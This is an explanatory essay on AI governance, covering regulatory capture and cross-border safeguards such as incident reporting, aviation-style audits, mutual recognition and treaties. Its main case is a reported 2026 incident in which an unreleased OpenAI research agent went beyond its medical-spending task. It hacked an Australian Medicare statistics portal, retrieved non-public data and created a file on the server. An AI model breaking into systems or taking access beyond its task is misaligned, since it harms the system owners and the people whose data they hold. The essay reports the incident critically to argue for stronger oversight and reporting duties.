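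Capture is a different problem, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the organisations it supervises. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, makes roughly this accusation against the Dutch data protection authority, which had found serious problems with many of the tax authority's algorithms. The tax authority maintained that the regulator had only raised doubts about whether the algorithms were lawful. Regulatory markets are probably the most vulnerable to capture, because companies choose and pay their regulators. Liability is the least vulnerable, because the injured person has a strong reason to oppose the company and the judge doesn't depend on its business. Companies can still lobby for laws that limit what injured people can claim.

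The most serious objection is that a strong state may enforce the wrong values. China's rules for chatbots have precise tests, official checks and real consequences, and the government uses them partly to suppress political criticism. Powers to inspect and withdraw AI systems are dangerous under such a government and safer where independent courts can overturn the regulator's decisions, as the EU's Court of Justice can overturn the Commission's.

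This objection is strongest against legal alignment. Kolt and colleagues base their case on laws made through legitimate, accountable processes, so it doesn't extend to a dictatorship's laws. But a developer that has built a system to follow local law could easily supply one that follows abusive laws. Human officials sometimes refuse cruel orders or carry them out slowly, and a fully obedient system would remove that last protection.

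Rights of appeal are of little use without independent judges, and a whistleblower may end up in prison. A technical standard from an international body can still help, because the government can't quietly rewrite it and outsiders can compare the government's conduct with it. People inside the country would still need help from elsewhere to use what the comparison revealed.

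## What could make safeguards hold across borders?

Regulators, courts and rights of appeal mostly stop at a country's border, but an AI system can do harm in another country without anyone exporting a product. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out for almost three months.

### An email to a public inbox

The agent was an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files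 and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
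| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office had been told | 92 |

Australian law does not seem to have required OpenAI to send even that email. Australia's duties to report breaches mostly fall on the organisation whose own systems or data are affected, and OpenAI was the intruder. Under the privacy law, a company has to assess a suspected breach of the personal data it holds within 30 days and then notify the regulator (Gunning 2023, *Australian Privacy Regulator Sues in Data Breach Case*). This duty has been enforced against a pathology company, which paid A$5.8 million in 2025 for failures that included slow notification (Vincent 2025, *$5.8 Million Privacy Penalty*). Operators of critical infrastructure have reporting duties too (Mondaq, *Cybersecurity Comparative Guide*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic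 acknowledged to parliament that notifying others was at their discretion (CNA, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). California's incident-reporting law would not have filled the gap, since its reports go to the state's own emergency office.

Criminal law was not much more help. Australia prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, but the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's intention or knowledge, which is very difficult when nobody told the agent to do what it did. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports, says that the agent broke no current law and that police had not opened an investigation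 because nobody had formally reported a crime. The legal question therefore remains open.

On 6 October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying the company was "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions" and reports that he said it would support a legal duty to disclose.

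A deadline alone would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would have received the email by 15 August instead of on 10 September. But the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because a deadline of this type starts when the company knows. Companies therefore also need a duty to monitor their agents. OpenAI says it now monitors them in real time during tests, and Kwon told the committee that this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

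Somebody competent also has to receive the warning. Services Australia took about a day and a half to notice the email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An earlier national audit had rated the agency's procedures for cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented them as introducing mandatory reporting, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government should "consider" it. The review likewise recommends only considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The parliamentary committee's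 final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), recommends barring regulators from penalising companies on the basis of certain information the law requires them to disclose, though regulators could still investigate independently.

But an Australian law would mostly protect Australians, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. If every country sets its own reporting deadline and form, a company will have to work out dozens of them during an emergency. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review mention Australia's work on a global approach to common standards for reporting safety incidents. Civil aviation already has such an approach.

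### How aviation checks the checkers

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO sets common standards on subjects from pilot licences to runway markings. A state that does not follow a standard has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ. States must recognise each other's pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. A Kenyan airliner can therefore land in Frankfurt without German engineers certifying it again.

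For about fifty years, nobody systematically checked whether states enforced ICAO's standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later the FAA, the American aviation regulator, began to assess whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to those standards. It rates the government's oversight, not the individual airline. If a country falls into Category 2, the lower rating, its airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States under closer scrutiny but can't add new ones. American airlines also can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

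ICAO made its own audits compulsory in 1999. Its auditors put several hundred questions to each state, covering the law, the aviation authority, licensing, operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and airports. The score is simple:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions scores 70%. ICAO originally kept the detailed results confidential, but states agreed in 2006 to make them public.

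The world average score for aviation oversight has been a little under 70% in recent years. The United Arab Emirates scored almost 99% in the middle of the last decade, while Thailand scored about 34% in 2015. India improved from about 70% in 2018 to about 85% in 2022. Many states score lowest on having enough qualified technical staff and higher on having the right laws. Since all these states had the same standards, the differences are good evidence that common standards don't produce equal oversight. The score doesn't measure how many of a state's aircraft crash.

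An average can also hide a dangerous gap, because every question counts equally. ICAO therefore flags any "significant safety concern" separately, and in 2015 it flagged Thailand over how the country certified airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers, and that December the FAA lowered Thailand's rating. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines. By 2017 its score had risen to about 65% and ICAO had removed the flag, but the FAA did not restore its rating until 2025.

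ICAO can't fine Thailand or close its airports. The pressure came from other countries, which could refuse flights that Thailand wanted. States accept the audits largely because their airlines need to land abroad and because a foreign airliner could crash on their own citizens. The system is also narrower than it might seem, since the Chicago Convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft, and the auditors examine how a government supervises aviation, not its defence secrets.

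Recognition can also spread one regulator's mistakes to other countries. Foreign authorities had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, so they too approved the aircraft with a software fault that the FAA had missed. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and the United States followed two days later.

AI differs from aviation in ways that make aviation's approach less effective for it. An airline needs a country's permission to land there, but the agent that broke into the Medicare portal did not need Australia's permission to reach it. Nearly every country also has airspace or passengers that foreign airlines want, so it can withhold access to them. Only a few countries have leading AI developers. If Kenya refused access to an American model, it would probably hurt Kenyan users more than the developer. AI incidents can also be harder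 to detect than aircraft crashes, because finding them can require searching billions of records.

### Accepting another country's tests

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts an assessment done in another. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries for some ordinary products, including one with Australia that dates from the 1990s. Article 39 of the AI Act lets the EU authorise assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with it, if those bodies meet the Act's requirements. But this would do little for hiring tools, because vendors assess their own tools and so there is no outside assessment to recognise.

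Countries would find it easier to accept each other's measurements if each still made its own legal judgment. Suppose an Australian laboratory confirms a hiring tool's pass rates for men and women. Regulators in Berlin and Nairobi could accept those figures and decide for themselves whether the gap was lawful. They would still have to check that the tool behaved the same way on local applicants, whose CVs may look quite different.

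When countries recognise each other's AI assessors, some assessors may be too lenient, as can happen when auditors compete for clients. Suppose ten countries have such an agreement, and each has an independent 5% chance of having a badly lenient assessor. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and vendors would have good reason to seek out that assessor. In aviation, audits of each state's oversight limit this problem. An AI agreement would need similar audits, and importing countries would need the right to repeat tests and suspend recognition.

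### Joint testing by AI institutes

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members include the United States, the UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, but not China.

The network had run three joint testing exercises by mid-2025. One tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Another tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The institutes mostly learned about testing itself, such as how wording, settings and automatic grading change the results. This is groundwork for recognising each other's measurements, since a German regulator can't rely on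 a Kenyan score without knowing how the Kenyan institute produced it.

However, the network can't demand access to a model or stop a release. Australia's parliamentary committee wants to require AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them with "employee-like access", and Piper Alderman reports that companies training models offshore could meet this requirement through the network. Australia would then rely on another country's evaluators, much as it relies on another country's aviation inspectors.

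This would work only if the institute in the developer's country could see the relevant information and was free to share it. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has worked with developers mainly through voluntary agreements. If a developer can limit what the centre sees, it can also limit what the centre reports to Australia. There is also no equivalent of ICAO's audit to assess each institute's quality.

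### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed. Signing shows an intention to join, but a state must ratify the convention before the main duties apply to it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. A year after opening, it had more than a dozen signatures but apparently no ratifications.

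The convention would require effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. People affected would have to get enough information to challenge a decision. In many countries, rejected job applicants can't count on getting that information. But each state can choose to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to deal with those companies through other measures. States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it doesn't cover national defence.

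The convention also mostly leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Medicare agent was an unreleased model, so OpenAI could have argued that the convention didn't cover it. States that join must report to a conference of the parties, but nobody inspects them. The exemptions probably made it easier for states to sign, but they leave the convention weakest where a cross-border incident may be most dangerous.

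### Conditions for entry

A government can set its own conditions if it has a market or resources that developers want. An Australian committee recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in the country only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia has some leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships with proposed data centres there.

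However, a condition on training in Australia would not by itself cover an agent that OpenAI trains elsewhere. To cover the Medicare case, Australia would have to make market access depend on how a company behaves everywhere. For instance, it could require any developer that sells in Australia to report break-ins by its unreleased models too. The FAA similarly makes foreign airlines' entry to the American market depend on how their home governments supervise them.

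Such conditions can provoke retaliation. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its news levies had already angered the Trump administration. International trade rules may also constrain conditions that look protectionist. A small country is more vulnerable to US retaliation than the EU is, and even strict rules in a large market don't always change what companies do elsewhere. If a group of countries set the same condition, it would be harder for a developer to abandon them or for the US to punish them. In September 2026 Australia and more than 20 other countries backed a Finnish-Norwegian call for control of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). That call could be a starting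 point for common conditions, although it is much easier for a country to support a call than to turn away a product.

### Help for small regulators

ICAO also helps states fix the faults its auditors find, and some states pool their expertise. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and their neighbours share inspectors through a joint aviation safety agency. The World Health Organization similarly shares its full assessments of medicines with national regulators, which then don't have to repeat the laboratory work and aim to decide on approval within 90 days.

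An East African AI laboratory could test hiring tools on local CVs and in Kiswahili, then give the results to each country's data regulator. This would be one of the cheaper improvements, and the countries would not need identical discrimination laws. It would not raise Kenya's small fines, but it would give the Kenyan regulator and job applicants evidence they now lack.

An even cheaper first step would be for every government to publish one contact point for AI incidents and keep somebody on duty there. In the Medicare case, Services Australia left OpenAI's email unread for more than a day, even though it belongs to a rich government and had a security centre that operated around the clock. Countries with fewer staff are likely to need help running a contact point before they need a sophisticated testing programme.

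### How much do countries have to agree on?

Common institutions for AI need far more agreement between countries for some goals than for others. Some critics think these institutions can't work because countries don't share the values the institutions would enforce. China's chatbot rules protect "core socialist values", while Australia's government promises AI standards "with our values as the benchmark" in *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton). The two governments seem unlikely to agree on a common benchmark.

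| Goal | What countries must agree on | What they can still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of AI break-ins | Whom to contact, how soon and what to report | Almost everything else |
| Comparable tests | How to run a test and record its results | Which results are acceptable |
| Keeping AI from helping with biological weapons | That the danger is serious, and which kinds of help to block | Most other uses of AI |
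| Fair hiring | Which gaps between groups are wrong | Fairly little |
| What chatbots may say about politics | How far people should be free to criticise a government | Very little |

Nuclear safety is a good precedent for the first row. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected the fallout in April 1986. By September, governments had agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and both the Soviet Union and the United States signed it. The two countries still disagreed about free speech, property and how to choose a government, but both wanted to be warned of a nuclear accident before the fallout reached them.

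Even notification requires some agreement on which incidents are worth reporting. Australian ministers called the Medicare break-in both "minor" and "unacceptable", and another government might not have reported it at all. A treaty could avoid much of this argument by tying the duty to report to a fact, such as a company's agent entering a foreign system without permission. But no notification treaty will make governments report their own deliberate break-ins to foreign computers.

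The United States and China have begun to discuss this type of cooperation. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. To use the channel, the two governments need to agree on which incidents justify a call.

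### Would powerful states let inspectors in?

The other common objection is that the United States and China will never accept foreign inspection of their most valuable technology. History partly supports this. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept international inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers have no such general duty. On AI, Trump has said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", and he would presumably resist an agency that could order an American company to stop training a model.

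Powerful states have accepted inspection when it was narrow and reciprocal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both the United States and China, even though those plants have trade secrets. The convention also lets a state demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected violation, but no state appears to have done so, which suggests that governments accept routine inspections more readily than accusations.

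AI is harder to inspect than a chemical plant in some respects. A company can copy a model and move it to another data centre. An inspector who learns how the model works may also leave with knowledge that a rival wants. These problems make a worldwide inspectorate with access to every laboratory very unlikely in the near future.

Aviation uses a less demanding approach, in which ICAO audits each national authority and that authority inspects the airlines. For AI, each government could supervise its own developers while outside auditors checked whether it had the legal powers, qualified staff and working procedures to do so. The auditors could ask how many unannounced tests the authority ran last year and what it did about failures, without examining any AI models themselves. But this requires a national authority to audit, and the United States has no federal AI regulator equivalent to the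 FAA.

Other countries can warn each other about break-ins, recognise each other's tests and set common terms for the companies that sell to them without American permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. They may be less willing to let evaluators read the records of an unreleased model, but countries that together form a large enough market could make that access a condition of doing business.
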